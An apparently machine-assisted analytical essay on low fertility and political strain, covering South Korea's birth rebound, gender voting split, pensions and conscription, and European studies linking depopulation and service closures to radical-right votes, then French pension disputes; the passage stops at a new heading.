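Delayed weddings probably explain much of the rise in those rates. Only about one Korean birth in twenty takes place outside marriage, and marriages rose by 14.8 per cent in 2024 and 8.1 per cent in 2025. In Lee's figures for 2024, the continuing fall in the share of women who were married would on its own have reduced births by 8,532, but a higher birth rate among married women in their thirties added 14,465. Newlyweds would explain that higher rate, because a couple who married last year are far more likely to have a baby than a couple who married ten years ago. A wave of late weddings therefore raises the birth rate of married women as a group even if nobody wants a larger family than before.

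The rebound may not last. In *Not just later*, the demographer Sam Hyun Yoo estimates that about 95 per cent of Koreans would eventually marry at the marriage rates of the early 1990s, but only around two-thirds of women, and fewer men, at those of the early 2020s. He finds that the pandemic mostly changed when people married and did not stop the long decline. Marriages fell by 1.2 per cent in August 2026 and by 11.7 per cent in September. The statistics ministry attributes the September drop to the Chuseok holiday, which had fallen in October the year before, and to a payment for newlyweds that starts in 2027 and gives couples a reason to wait. If the ministry is right, marriage registrations should jump early in 2027.

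The effect of policy is harder to assess. In June 2024 the government declared a "population emergency" and promised more support, including longer parental leave and cheaper housing loans. These promises could not have affected births until spring 2025, when births had already been rising for more than half a year. They may have raised births since then, or only persuaded couples to have children sooner. Using an economic model, Lee and Song (2025) estimate that childcare and education support, help with wedding costs and more equal treatment of women could together raise the fertility rate from 0.75 to about 1.2.

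Payments to parents may do less to raise the birth rate in a country where parents compete through their children's schooling. The Korea Herald's *A brief respite* (2026) puts spending on private tutoring at a record 27.5 trillion won ($20.3 billion) in 2025, with the poorest fifth of households spending 8.4 per cent of their income on it. A family that receives a child allowance can spend it on more lessons, and other families then have to do the same to keep up. The editorial cites a study by the Bank of Korea and two other bodies, which estimated that women born between 1970 and 1975 would have had an average of 2.45 children instead of 1.92 without this competition for status.

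The yearly figures cannot show whether Korean women will end up having more children, because postponed births raise the current rate without making families larger. Births have shifted to older ages, which is consistent with postponement. Between 2020 and 2025, births per 1,000 women fell from 30.6 to 21.2 among those aged 25 to 29 and rose from 42.3 to 52.1 among those aged 35 to 39. The rebound depends largely on women born between 1991 and 1995, whose final number of children will not be clear until they reach 45, between 2036 and 2040.

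Delayed births may also be lowering the yearly rate. The average age of mothers rose by another 0.2 years in 2025. If every birth were delayed by that amount, about a fifth of a year's births would move into the next year, and the rate without the delay would be 0.80 ÷ 0.8, or 1.0. This correction is crude, since the average age also depends on how many women there are at each age. It suggests that 0.8 somewhat understates the eventual size of Korean families, though even one child per woman would halve each generation.

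It is also unclear how long the larger generation will keep raising the number of births. Some officials fear that the boost will fade in 2027, while Lee expects the number of women aged 30 to 34 to grow until at least 2030. Later generations are much smaller. South Korea had about 715,000 births in 1995 and fewer than 500,000 in 2002.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Burn-Murdoch's *Why birth rates are falling everywhere all at once* points out that the UN expected 350,000 Korean births in 2023, about 50 per cent more than the actual 230,000. Korea's own statisticians also overestimated births. According to Asia Economy's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*, even the pessimistic case in a projection they made more than a decade in advance was about 70,000 births too high for 2022.

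| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Korea, births in 2022, central case | 450,000 | 249,000 |
| UN, births in 2023 | 350,000 | 230,000 |
| Korean government in 2015, births in 2025 | 417,000 | 254,000 |
| Korean government in 2015, fertility rate in 2025 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Statistics Korea in December 2023, fertility rate in 2025 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The last forecast erred in the opposite direction and was too low. In 2021 the statistical office expected the rate to bottom out at 0.70 in 2024 and then recover, which was nearly right. Two years later, after more bad figures, it lowered the forecast to 0.65 (The Japan Times, 2023). The recovery began within months, and by 2025 the rate was above even the government's optimistic case of 0.75.

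The UN assumes that South Korea's fertility rate will climb to 1.0 by the middle of the century and 1.3 by 2100, a recovery that Fernández-Villaverde singled out as implausible. At 0.90, the country is well ahead of that path. Three years of rising rates are too few to settle a forecast for 2100, but they are evidence against simply extending the previous decline. Even with that recovery, the UN projects that the population will fall from 52 million to 22 million by 2100, according to Our World in Data. Keeping the population steady through immigration alone would take about nine net arrivals a year for every 1,000 residents, seven times the current rate.

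### A workforce on course to halve

People aged 15 to 64 made up 69.2 per cent of the population in 2025, the first time their share had been below 70 per cent, according to *韩国6月、二季度、上半年新生儿数都创纪录*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (潘, 2026). Workers aged 60 and over outnumbered those in their fifties for the first time since the count began in 1963. The working-age population peaked at 37.3 million in 2020, and Taipei Times (2023) cites an official projection that it will fall by almost half by 2070. Statistics Korea expects people of working age to make up only 45.8 per cent of the population by 2072, slightly less than the share of people over 65.

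The rebound barely changes these figures before the 2040s, and in the meantime it slightly worsens the ratio of dependants to workers.

The Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, projected in 2025 that the economy's potential growth, the pace it can sustain without overheating, would fall from about 1.5 per cent a year in the late 2020s to 0.7 per cent in the 2030s and 0.1 per cent in the 2040s. In its better case, where productivity rises faster, the economy grows by 0.5 per cent a year in the 2040s, and in its worse case it shrinks by 0.3 per cent a year. According to *全球最不爱生娃的国家，突然变了* (潘, 2026), the Bank of Korea has also warned of negative growth by 2050 if births do not recover. These figures are for total output, and growth in output per person would be higher.

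If Japan stayed calm partly because its fertility fell slowly, trouble should be easier to see in South Korea.

### Young men and young women vote apart

The most striking change in Korean politics is the split between young men and young women. In the 2022 presidential election, the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol of the People Power Party promised to abolish the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family. Most men in their twenties voted for him, while most women of the same age voted for Lee Jae-myung of the centre-left Democratic Party. The table gives exit polls from three elections, taken from Geum's *The Choice of the 20s*, the newsletter Blue Roof Politics and Kim's *Young men lean conservative, young women progressive* (2026). For 2025 and 2026, the conservative share includes the smaller Reform Party.

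| Voters under 30 | Men, Democratic | Women, Democratic | Men, conservative | Women, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2022 | 36.3% | 58.0% | 58.7% | 33.8% |
| President, 2025 | 24.0% | 58.1% | 74.1% | 35.6% |
| Local elections, 2026 | 33.0% | 66.4% | 59.0% | 27.9% |

Past demographic change may have contributed by leaving too many men looking for wives. In the 1970s and 1980s the state urged couples to have small families. Many parents wanted at least one son, and some used ultrasound and abortion to ensure they had one, so in 1990 about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls. Falling births add to the imbalance, because men tend to marry women a few years younger, of whom there are fewer. South Korea had about 640,000 births in 2000 but fewer than 500,000 in 2002, so men born in 2000 greatly outnumber women born in 2002. Women are also less eager to marry. A 2024 survey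 by the political scientists Mo and You, reported in *The Fight Over Gender Equality in South Korea* (2025), found that 26 per cent of single men in their twenties and thirties called marriage extremely or very important to them, compared with 8 per cent of single women.

Soosun You argues in *The Main Squeeze* that this shortage turns men against measures that help women. She and Mo tested the idea by telling some survey respondents, chosen at random, that women are much less likely than men to want to marry. Unmarried men of the usual marrying age who heard this became more hostile toward women and less willing to support more women in politics and business, or even measures against gender-based violence. Married men did not react. The random selection makes this good evidence of a mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show how many votes it changes, since the effect may wear off before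 an election.

Money and status matter as well. Soohyun Christine Lee of King's College London attributes young men's rightward shift to economic insecurity, combined with worry about the expectation that husbands provide for their families. Mo and You find that sexist views are most common among men who feel they are far below the position they should have reached. They also describe similar political splits between young men and women in Germany and the United States, where birth rates are roughly twice South Korea's, so such splits can occur without very low fertility.

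### Does the conflict lower births?

The causation could also run the other way, with hostility putting people off marriage. A study by the gender ministry and the Bank of Korea, described in Asia Economy's *Highest Gender Conflict Awareness Just Before Male Enlistment*, found that women who perceived more conflict between the sexes were less inclined to have children. *Antifeminist Sentiments and Marital Desire among Young Men*, based on a survey of 1,061 young Koreans, found that men who saw themselves as victims of feminism were much less keen to marry, while men who believed in male superiority were keener.

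These are correlations, and a woman who has already decided against marriage may notice more to dislike. Mo and You suspect that the shortage of wives makes men hostile and that this hostility makes marriage less attractive to women, which deepens the shortage. Their experiment tested only whether the shortage makes men hostile.

Gender conflict cannot be the original cause of South Korea's low birth rate, because fertility had been around 1.3 or below since the early 2000s and the bitter online feuds between feminists and their opponents began in the mid-2010s. The feuds could have contributed to the later drop, from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72. The rebound is some evidence against even that, since marriages and births rose while young men and women voted further apart than in 2022. But most of the additional mothers are in their thirties, and the political split is widest among people in their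 twenties, whose birth rate has hardly recovered. Births in this younger group will be a better test once its members reach the age at which Koreans now have children.

### The pension reform of 2025

South Korea's National Pension has one of the largest investment funds in the world, because it began only in 1988 and for decades had many contributors and few pensioners. Contributions had stayed at 9 per cent of wages since 1998, far too little to pay for the promised benefits. Official calculations in 2023 projected that the fund would run out in 2055. The system would then become pay-as-you-go and would cost up to 35 per cent of wages by the late 2070s.

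In March 2025 the National Assembly raised the pension contribution rate to 13 per cent, in steps of half a point a year from 2026 to 2033. An average earner who contributes for 40 years will receive a pension of 43 per cent of past earnings, instead of the planned 40 per cent. The changes should keep the fund going until 2064, about eight years longer than the latest estimate without them. The main parties left out both an automatic adjustment like the one Japan adopted in 2004 and the previous government's idea of raising contributions faster for older workers.

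The bill passed by 193 votes to 40, with 44 abstentions. Three days later, eight legislators in their thirties and forties, from both main parties and the Reform Party, held a joint press conference to oppose it. They objected that young people would pay the higher rate throughout their careers while older people gained at once, and they asked for more seats for their generation on the committee that would plan the next reform. The complaint about older people was only partly fair, because the higher benefit applies to contributions made from 2026 on, so people who had already retired got nothing from it. But somebody aged 25 in 2026 will be 63 when the fund runs out, two years below the pension age.

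The dispute did not cause mass protests or bring down a government. It may have helped Lee Jun-seok, the Reform Party's candidate for president that June, who wanted to separate young people's pensions from the debts of the old system. But his vote had more to do with gender than with pensions, since he won 37.2 per cent of the vote among men in their twenties and only 10.3 per cent among women of the same age, who face the same contributions.

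### Half as many conscripts

Nearly all able-bodied South Korean men must serve in the armed forces, and service in the army lasts 18 months. The number of 20-year-old men fell by about 30 per cent between 2019 and 2025, to 230,000. Over the same period the armed forces shrank by a fifth to 450,000, according to defence ministry figures released in 2025. North Korea has well over a million soldiers. Part of the South's reduction was deliberate, since earlier governments had planned for a smaller and better-equipped force. The military is also short of sergeants, partly because conscripts' pay has risen so much that a career in the lower ranks looks less attractive.

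The larger drop is still to come, because the 230,000 births of 2023 included only about 118,000 boys, who will turn 20 in 2043. If all of them served for 18 months, the forces would have 177,000 conscripts at any time (118,000 × 1.5), compared with up to 345,000 from today's 20-year-olds. The rebound of 2025 adds only about 18,000 men in 2045. Returning to two years of service would raise the 2043 figure to 236,000, but it would anger young men who already resent that women do not have to serve. In the study by the gender ministry and the Bank of Korea, men waiting to enlist perceived more gender conflict than other young men.

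The military hopes to replace many of the missing soldiers with machines. Its 2023 plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, relies on AI, drones and unmanned vehicles, and in 2025 the defence minister announced drone training for 500,000 troops. Cameras and sensors can take over much of the guard duty on the border with North Korea. They help less with occupying territory or moving supplies, which would take many people in a long war.

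The shortage of conscripts has not led to violence so far. South Korea's defence spending exceeds North Korea's entire estimated economic output, and the country has an alliance with the United States and a modern arms industry. The number of conscripts is only one of the things that deter an attack, though its decline is among the most certain effects of low fertility anywhere.

### The martial-law crisis of December 2024

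On 3 December 2024 President Yoon declared martial law, accusing his opponents of paralysing the state and sympathising with North Korea. Legislators got past soldiers and police into the National Assembly and voted the decree down within hours. They impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed with 49.2 per cent of the vote, and turnout was the highest for a presidential election since 1997, according to International IDEA's *Former opposition leader Lee Jae-myung wins snap presidential election* (2025).

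This was a far more serious breakdown than anything in Japan's recent history, but the main causes were political. Yoon faced a hostile parliamentary majority, elected in April 2024, that was cutting his budget, impeaching his officials and seeking an investigation of his wife. He believed claims that elections had been rigged, and the constitution gave him emergency powers.

Demography had a minor connection with the martial-law crisis through a dispute over doctors. In early 2024 the government sharply increased places at medical schools, arguing that the ageing country would be 15,000 doctors short by 2035, and thousands of trainee doctors walked out. The decree ordered them back to work within 48 hours. But the walkout was one grievance among many, and Yoon did not need it to start a confrontation with the Assembly.

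The other connection is the gender divide, which may have helped Yoon into office. He won in 2022 by only 0.7 percentage points, so almost any group of his supporters could be said to have decided the result. He led by 22 points among men in their twenties but trailed by 24 among women of that age. His antifeminist campaign would have gained him votes overall only if it attracted more men than it drove away women, and we can't tell from the exit poll whether it did. The divide did affect what happened after the decree. Mo and You note that young women joined the rallies against Yoon in large numbers, while many young men turned out to defend him.

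### Robots and the Hyundai dispute

South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, the most of any country and more than six times the world average, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Its industry is unusually concentrated in cars and electronics, which use many robots in every country. The shrinking workforce is not the main reason for the high number of robots, because South Korea already ranked at or near the top in the early 2010s, when its working-age population was still growing. But the government now treats automation partly as a response to demographic decline. Its 2026 budget set aside about 10 trillion won for AI, roughly three times as much as the year before, including funding for AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment.

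In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented a production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It planned to use the robots at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, starting with sorting parts, and to build the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year. Within weeks, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea said that no Atlas robot would enter its members' workplaces without an agreement between labour and management. It feared that the company would replace well-paid workers with machines that cost far less to run. President Lee Jae-myung, whose party is close to the unions, answered that nobody could escape such a change and that society had to adapt to it.

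The union's resistance makes sense even in a country that is running out of workers. Hyundai has no shortage of applicants. When it advertised 400 production jobs in 2023, so many people applied that the recruitment website crashed. The shortages are in small firms, farms, shipyards and care homes, where pay is lower. A 50-year-old assembly worker who lost a job at Hyundai would have to take a large pay cut to work there. The union also wants the retirement age raised from 60 to as high as 64, because the state pension age will soon rise to 65. Hyundai could avoid dismissals by using robots to replace the thousands of workers who will retire in the coming years, but young Koreans would then lose the chance to get some of the country's best manual jobs.

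## Shrinking regions of Europe and the vote for the radical right

Europe offers better evidence than Japan that people in shrinking places turn against the established parties. Rural Japan has been losing people for decades, yet the nationalist party Sanseito won its constituency seats in populous prefectures. In *Emigration and Radical Right Populism* (2022), Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues cite projections that about two-thirds of Europe's 1,216 counties will have fewer people in 2050 than in 2019. They expect this to help the radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites.

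The proposed chain of events starts when young adults leave a small town to study or work in a city. They have their children there, while the older residents who stay behind have few or none. The town runs short of pupils and taxpayers, and the school closes, followed by the clinic, the bus route and the last shop. The remaining residents conclude that the governing parties have abandoned them and vote for a party that shares this view. Low birth rates matter early in the chain because, as in rural Japan, they remove the surplus of young people that once made up for the departures.

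The instability in question is electoral upheaval. None of the research below concerns riots or violence.

### Departures and votes in Sweden

The most detailed test comes from Sweden, where a population register records every legal resident's municipality. Dancygier and colleagues used it to count how many people left each of the country's 290 municipalities, for elsewhere in Sweden or abroad, between one general election and the next. They combined these counts with the results of the five elections from 2002 to 2018 in about 5,800 precincts of around 1,200 voters each. Over those years the Sweden Democrats, a party that once had links to neo-Nazi groups, grew from less than 2 per cent of the national vote to more than 17 per cent.

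Simply comparing shrinking places with growing ones would be misleading, since they differ in many other ways. The researchers instead compared each precinct with itself over time. Their basic model is

Sweden Democrat vote share = the precinct's usual level + the national change at that election + *δ* × departures per 100 residents

The precinct's usual level accounts for lasting differences, such as those between a university town and a mining town, and the national change accounts for the party's rise across the country. The number *δ* measures how much better than expected the party did in a precinct when more people than usual had left the municipality. It was 0.41 percentage points, and between 0.38 and 0.44 with controls for unemployment, incomes, inequality, the age and sex of the population and the number of people moving in. Arrivals made no measurable difference to the vote. The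 Social Democrats lost most from departures, about 0.7 points for each additional person per 100 who left.

Two members of the team described the result in The Conversation (2024) as half a point for every 1 per cent of the population lost. This wording is a little loose, because the study counted everyone who left without subtracting those who arrived. In the average municipality, for every 100 residents, 12.9 people left between elections and 14.3 moved in, so a place could grow even if many people left.

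The effect is also small compared with the party's national growth. If departures rose from 13 to 15 per 100 residents, the model would predict about 0.8 percentage points more for the Sweden Democrats, whose national vote share grew by more than 15 points. The method deliberately excludes that national growth, so it can help explain why the party grew faster in some places than in others, but not why it grew nearly everywhere.

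There is some evidence that departures caused the change in votes. The party did not gain votes before a wave of departures, which counts against the idea that people were leaving places already turning to the radical right. The researchers also calculated that a hidden cause would have to be about six times as powerful as unemployment to account for the whole result. This evidence is not conclusive, and *Emigration as an electoral issue* cautions that regions with high emigration have a lot in common that researchers cannot always measure. For instance, a sawmill that cuts its apprenticeships might drive out the young and anger their parents without raising the unemployment figures much.

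### Who leaves, and who changes their mind

When people leave a region, its election results can change even if nobody changes their mind. Those who leave tend to be younger and better educated than those who stay, and such voters are less likely to support the radical right. In surveys from 2017 to 2020, Swedes who had changed municipality in the previous four years were 2.6 percentage points less likely to support the Sweden Democrats than those who had not. Something similar may have happened in Poland, where *Migrants’ Missing Votes* finds larger vote shares for right-wing parties in counties that many people left after the country joined the European Union in 2004.

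The departure of people who don't vote for the radical right can explain only a small part of the Swedish effect. The Sweden Democrats won an average of 8.3 per cent of the vote in a precinct over the period. If one resident in 100 leaves, and none of those leaving would have voted for the party, its share among the rest rises to 8.3 ÷ 0.99, or just under 8.4 per cent. That is a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with the 0.4 that the researchers found.

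The Social Democrats' losses support the same conclusion. People who moved were 6.4 points less likely to support the party than people who stayed, so departures should have raised its share of the vote. Its share fell instead, while turnout did not change, so some of the people who stayed must have switched parties.

Voters seem to have reacted to the decline of their whole municipality, not only to empty houses on their own street. Among precincts that had lost equal numbers of residents, the Sweden Democrats did better where more people had left the surrounding municipality. The effect was about 0.7 points per departure in sparsely and moderately populated municipalities and roughly zero in densely populated ones, where a school or a bus route can survive the loss of a few families.

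Residents noticed the decline in services. Immigration Policy Lab's *Migration is Driving Support For the Radical Right* (2024) reports that satisfaction with local services was lower where more people were leaving, based on yearly surveys covering more than 90 per cent of Swedish municipalities. Of the 366 newspaper articles about local depopulation and politics examined for the study, 59 per cent mentioned worsening public services and only 9 per cent the arrival of immigrants. In an interview, a former Social Democratic minister for rural affairs joked that the Sweden Democrats gain five votes every time someone hits a pothole. Politicians and party officials also talked about wounded pride. The former minister recalled that the mayor of a municipality that had shrunk from 15,000 people to 6,000 called the result "collective depression".

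One difficulty with this explanation is timing. Dancygier and colleagues doubt that the tax revenue lost when high earners leave would damage local services within a single four-year term. The departures they measured may partly reflect a decline that began long before.

The protest vote may also be temporary. Dancygier and colleagues expect the Sweden Democrats to lose some of their appeal in shrinking municipalities they help govern, because the party can't easily bring young people back either.

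### When the school closes

Researchers can test the later part of the chain more directly when a government closes a service in some places but not others. In Italy, a 2010 reform required municipalities below a population threshold, generally 5,000 residents, to share services such as policing and waste collection with their neighbours. Municipalities just above the threshold were much like those just below it but did not have to share. *Profiting from Neoliberalism* (Cremaschi, 2025) compares the two groups before and after the reform. In the municipalities that had to share, access to services got worse and support for radical-right parties such as the League rose.

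Attitudes to immigrants also worsened in those municipalities, although immigrants had not caused the cuts. Cremaschi attributes this to the radical right, which presents a shortage of services as an excess of users. If a doctor's surgery is full, a party can promise to pay for another doctor or to keep some of the patients out, and the second promise doesn't require higher taxes. Nearly 1,700 doctors' practices in England have closed or merged since 2013. Cremaschi and his colleagues find that affected patients became more likely to support the UK Independence Party or its political successor, Reform UK. The shift was stronger in areas with more immigrants.

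Poor services can also affect how people interpret other misfortunes. Between 2014 and 2016 a plant disease killed millions of olive trees in southern Puglia, in the heel of Italy, and stopped about 200 kilometres from where it had started. Support for the radical right rose in the affected area compared with neighbouring olive-growing districts. It rose most in communities that had long lacked good access to public services, where people saw the epidemic as one more case of neglect.

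Denmark closed 315 schools and 30 hospitals between 2005 and 2019. Nyholt's *School and hospital closures increase support for right-wing populist parties* finds that the effect of a school closure depended on the distance to the next school. Where the next school was more than 2.5 kilometres away, right-wing populist parties gained about one percentage point at the first local election after the closure and about three at the second. These are large gains for parties that usually won around 10 per cent in such elections. Where another school was nearby, a closure had little or no effect.

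Evidence from France suggests that the right is not the only side that can benefit from local decline. The number of schools in France fell from 65,673 in 1995 to 44,974 in 2022. In *Ne me quitte pas! School closures and electoral outcomes in France*, Fernandes and Tavares compared presidential election results over that period in villages that lost their only school and villages that kept theirs. They weighted the villages that kept a school so that, as a group, they resembled those that lost one in population, age, education, jobs, income and distance to the next school.

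| Effect of losing the only school | Change in vote share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Far left | −0.53 |
| Left, mainly the Socialists | +0.97 |
| Liberals | no clear effect |
| Mainstream right | −0.74 |
| National Rally | +0.53 |
| Other far-right parties | no clear effect |

The National Rally, the main French party of the radical right, gained 0.44 points at the first election after a closure. This advantage lasted for several elections and then disappeared. The left gained nothing measurable at the first two elections, but gained between about 0.9 and 2.5 points at later ones. The National Rally gained in villages where many people had already been abstaining and the mainstream parties were weak, while the left gained in villages where it had been strong before.

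Closing a school did not affect the vote in villages that had another one, which fits the Danish finding about distance. Fernandes and Tavares allowed for each village's population and age structure in the censuses from 1968 to 1990, in case long-term decline rather than the closures explained the change in votes. This reduced the estimated effects of closures only slightly.

The left's late gains may partly reflect the collapse of the Socialist vote, which fell from 29 per cent nationally in the 2012 presidential election to less than 2 per cent in 2022. If the villages that lost their schools had fewer Socialist voters to start with, the party had fewer votes to lose there, and some of the apparent gain would just be a smaller loss than elsewhere.

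Even so, the results suggest that cuts in services do not automatically produce radical-right voters. In 2017 the French left's candidate, Benoît Hamon, campaigned on the issue, promising every citizen a school, a hospital and a post office within 30 minutes. Cremaschi notes that voters may not believe such promises from parties that carried out earlier cuts.

Governments have tried to keep some services going with subsidies and technology. Sweden supports grocery shops in remote places, and in 2021 Spain announced an $11.9 billion plan that included improving mobile internet coverage in rural areas. A fast connection can bring a doctor's appointment or a lesson to a village with no clinic or school. It is a poorer substitute for the meeting place and local jobs that, according to Fernandes and Tavares, a village school also provides.

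### Spain and the growing industrial regions

More than three-quarters of Spain's municipalities have lost population since 2001, and Spaniards call the worst affected areas of the interior "Empty Spain". Yet between 2011 and 2019, depopulation usually benefited the mainstream conservative People's Party rather than the radical right. In municipalities that had lost population over the previous seven or eight years, the party's vote share was 0.37 percentage points higher than it would have been with a stable population. The Socialists' share was 0.23 points lower and that of the left-wing Podemos 0.42 points lower. In a village of about 160 people, depopulation raised the People's Party's share by 1.5 points.

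Most of this probably reflects who stayed. Older Spaniards are more likely to vote for the People's Party, so its share rises when young people leave, even if nobody changes their vote. Vox, Spain's main radical-right party, did worse in small municipalities that were losing people, and the loss of schools and clinics did not raise its vote there. Unlike the Sweden Democrats, Vox had gained support mainly through Spanish nationalism and opposition to Catalan independence, which have little to do with local services.

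Vox did gain in the most extreme cases. Officials classify a municipality as at risk of depopulation if its population is falling, deaths exceed births and it has fewer than 12.5 inhabitants per square kilometre. After a municipality entered this category, support for Vox rose and the People's Party eventually lost votes. This suggests that voters can stay loyal to a party through considerable decline, but abandon it when their village might disappear.

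Vox also does well in places where the population is growing. Sánchez-García and Llamazares, in *Urban jungle, radical roar*, examined 27,680 urban neighbourhoods at the election of November 2019. The party's share was about one percentage point higher in neighbourhoods that had grown over the previous ten years than in those with a stable population. The difference was 1.57 points in towns and suburbs but only 0.32 in cities. They suggest that newcomers compete with residents for housing, school places and appointments, especially in suburbs that already had few services. Their data cover a single election, so they could not follow neighbourhoods through time as the Swedish researchers did. People inclined to vote for Vox may simply have moved to new suburbs.

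The same pattern appears across the continent. The Immigration Policy Lab plots the radical-right vote against net migration in 28 European countries and finds higher support in counties that lost many people, but also in those that gained many.

*Electoral outcomes of party families across regional development types in Europe* (Refisch, 2026) sorts 855 regions into six types by their economy, population and education relative to the national average, and compares how each party family did in them in national elections between 2021 and early 2025. The radical right was strongest in ageing regions that had lost jobs, such as central France and rural eastern Germany. But it was also stronger than average in regions with modern, growing industry, including much of southern Germany and Lombardy, where industry provides 30 per cent of jobs and the economy has grown as fast as in the capitals.

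Decline cannot explain the radical right's support in those industrial regions. Refisch offers two other reasons. The regions have many manual workers and relatively few graduates, so they have more of the people who tend to vote for the radical right anywhere. Their residents may also fear losing what they have to foreign competition, even though they have done well so far. Social democratic parties still do better than average in both types of disadvantaged region, so people in places that are poor or losing population have not abandoned the left everywhere.

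### Low births or migration?

When birth rates fall, a town can start to shrink even if no more people leave than before. If a town of 10,000 people loses 100 more people to migration each year than it gains, it stays the same size as long as births exceed deaths by 100, as they might in a young population with large families. If deaths exceed births by 50, it loses 150 people a year. The decline speeds up over time because the people who leave have their children elsewhere.

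Most of the electoral research measures migration or its consequences rather than births. The Swedish model uses the number of departures, and the French one uses the number of school closures. Fernandes and Tavares name falling births and internal migration together as the most common reason for the closures, alongside the government's preference for larger schools. They also note that the French birth rate was relatively stable while thousands of schools closed.

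Sweden and France had some of the highest fertility rates in Europe during the years studied, mostly between 1.7 and 2 children per woman. In Spain, the rate was around 1.3 and the link between depopulation and support for the radical right was weaker. Three countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but very low fertility is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for depopulation to increase support for the radical right.

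Low births matter more in the long run. In Refisch's ageing regions, for example, slightly more people moved in than out between 2011 and 2021, on average about 0.5 a year for every 1,000 residents. With migration roughly in balance, such a region shrinks mainly because deaths exceed births. Deaths may exceed births there because the people who would now be parents moved away in earlier decades.

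Eastern Germany lost people both through migration and because deaths exceeded births. After reunification in 1990 most of its industry collapsed, young people went west to find work, and many of those who stayed put off having children. Births fell from about 199,000 in 1989 to 79,000 in 1994, when the fertility rate was 0.77 children per woman, close to South Korea's in recent years. Excluding Berlin, the population fell from 14.8 million in 1990 to 12.6 million in 2022. Over roughly that period, about 1.2 million more people moved from east to west than in the other direction. Deaths must have exceeded births by at least the remaining million, and by more than that because immigration from abroad offset some of the loss. Natural decrease therefore reduced the population about as much as the move west did, though the two are hard to separate because many of those who left were young women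 who then had children in the west.

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's main radical-right party, won about 32 per cent in the east at the federal election of February 2025 and 18 per cent in the west. The demographic shock was also concentrated in the east, but it came well before the AfD's rise. Many schools closed at the end of the 1990s, when the small generations born early in that decade reached primary school. The AfD was founded in 2013, by which time eastern fertility had caught up with the western rate. A few years later, the net flow of people to the west had stopped. In 2009, when the damage was more recent, the east's protest party was Die Linke, a left-wing party descended from the old ruling communists, which won 28.5 per cent there. Depopulation may have created a lasting distrust of the main parties, but it cannot on its own explain why those voters later turned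 to the right. A more likely reason is the arrival of about a million asylum seekers in Germany in 2015, which the AfD made its main issue.

Attitudes and local traditions also differ. Deppisch and Klärner (2025), in *Discontent in ‘left-behind places’*, cite surveys from 2024 in which about 30 per cent of eastern Germans agreed with xenophobic statements, compared with 19 per cent in the west. They review several studies that connect population decline and ageing in the east with support for the AfD, but also one that finds poor infrastructure has no effect anywhere in Germany. They also held group discussions in rural municipalities, both prosperous and poor, with high and low AfD votes. They conclude that the party does best where people are unhappy with the opportunities around them and the prevailing local opinion is already right of centre. Two villages without a school can therefore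 vote quite differently.

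## France: pension reform and the fall of governments

France has had one of Europe's higher birth rates for most of the past half-century. Its total fertility rate was about 2 as late as 2014, and at 1.56 in 2025 it was still almost twice South Korea's. Yet more than a million people protested in 2023 against a plan to raise the pension age, and pensions were among the issues when two prime ministers fell in 2024 and 2025. France is a good test of whether an ageing country can have a crisis over pensions without very low birth rates.

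### From the reform to its suspension

President Emmanuel Macron won a second term in April 2022, but his allies lost their majority in the National Assembly two months later. In January 2023 his prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, proposed to raise the minimum pension age from 62 to 64, by three months for each successive birth year. She also wanted to bring forward a rule that workers need 43 years of contributions for a full pension. All the main trade unions opposed the plan. On 7 March the police counted 1.28 million demonstrators, and the unions claimed 3.5 million.

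On 16 March, fearing defeat, Borne used Article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a government pass a bill without a vote in the Assembly unless deputies bring the government down. A no-confidence motion failed by nine votes four days later. Some protests then turned violent, but the Constitutional Council upheld the new pension age and Macron signed the law on 14 April.

In June 2024 Macron dissolved the Assembly after the National Rally won the European elections. The new Assembly had three hostile blocs (the left, Macron's allies, and the National Rally with its partners), none close to a majority. Every prime minister since has depended on opponents choosing not to vote against the government.

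| Prime minister | Vote | What the government wanted to do about pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Élisabeth Borne | Survived by 9 votes, March 2023 | Raise the minimum age to 64 |
| Michel Barnier | Lost, December 2024 | Delay part of the yearly increase |
| François Bayrou | Lost, September 2025 | Freeze pensions for a year |
| Sébastien Lecornu | Survived by 18 votes, October 2025 | Suspend the 2023 reform |

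Barnier lost office over the social security budget. He had already softened his plan to delay the pension increase, but Marine Le Pen of the National Rally insisted on the full increase in January, and her deputies joined the left in voting him out. Bayrou called a confidence vote on his plan to save about €44 billion and lost. The plan would have frozen pensions and most other benefits and abolished two public holidays.

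Lecornu resigned in October 2025, less than a day after naming his cabinet, but Macron reappointed him that week. He then offered to suspend the pension reform, and enough Socialists declined to support no-confidence motions for him to stay in office. Parliament adopted the suspension that December. *Who is affected by France's pension reform suspension* (Lilley, 2026) reports that it took effect in September 2026 and lasts until early 2028. The head of the main state pension fund expected nearly 70,000 more people to retire in 2026 because of it, according to RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026).

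The dispute reopened with the social security budget for 2027. Deputies rejected the bill almost unanimously on 23 October, as Boursorama's *L'Assemblée rejette à la quasi-unanimité le budget de la "Sécu"* (2026) reports. According to Yehaiten's *Retraite à 64 ans* (2026), the Senate, where the right and centre have a majority, voted in November to bring back the 2023 reform. On 26 November a committee of deputies and senators failed to find a compromise.

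According to LCP's *Budget de la Sécu*, this left Lecornu with two options. He could use Article 49.3, but a successful no-confidence motion would then bring down both the government and the budget. Or he could enact the budget by ordinance, and it would apply even if deputies later removed him. Neither would settle the matter for long, because France elects a president in 2027, and Cercle de l’Épargne's *Interrogations sur le système français de retraite avant la publication du rapport* (2026) points out that the next government will be free to continue, amend or repeal the reform.

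### What French pensions cost

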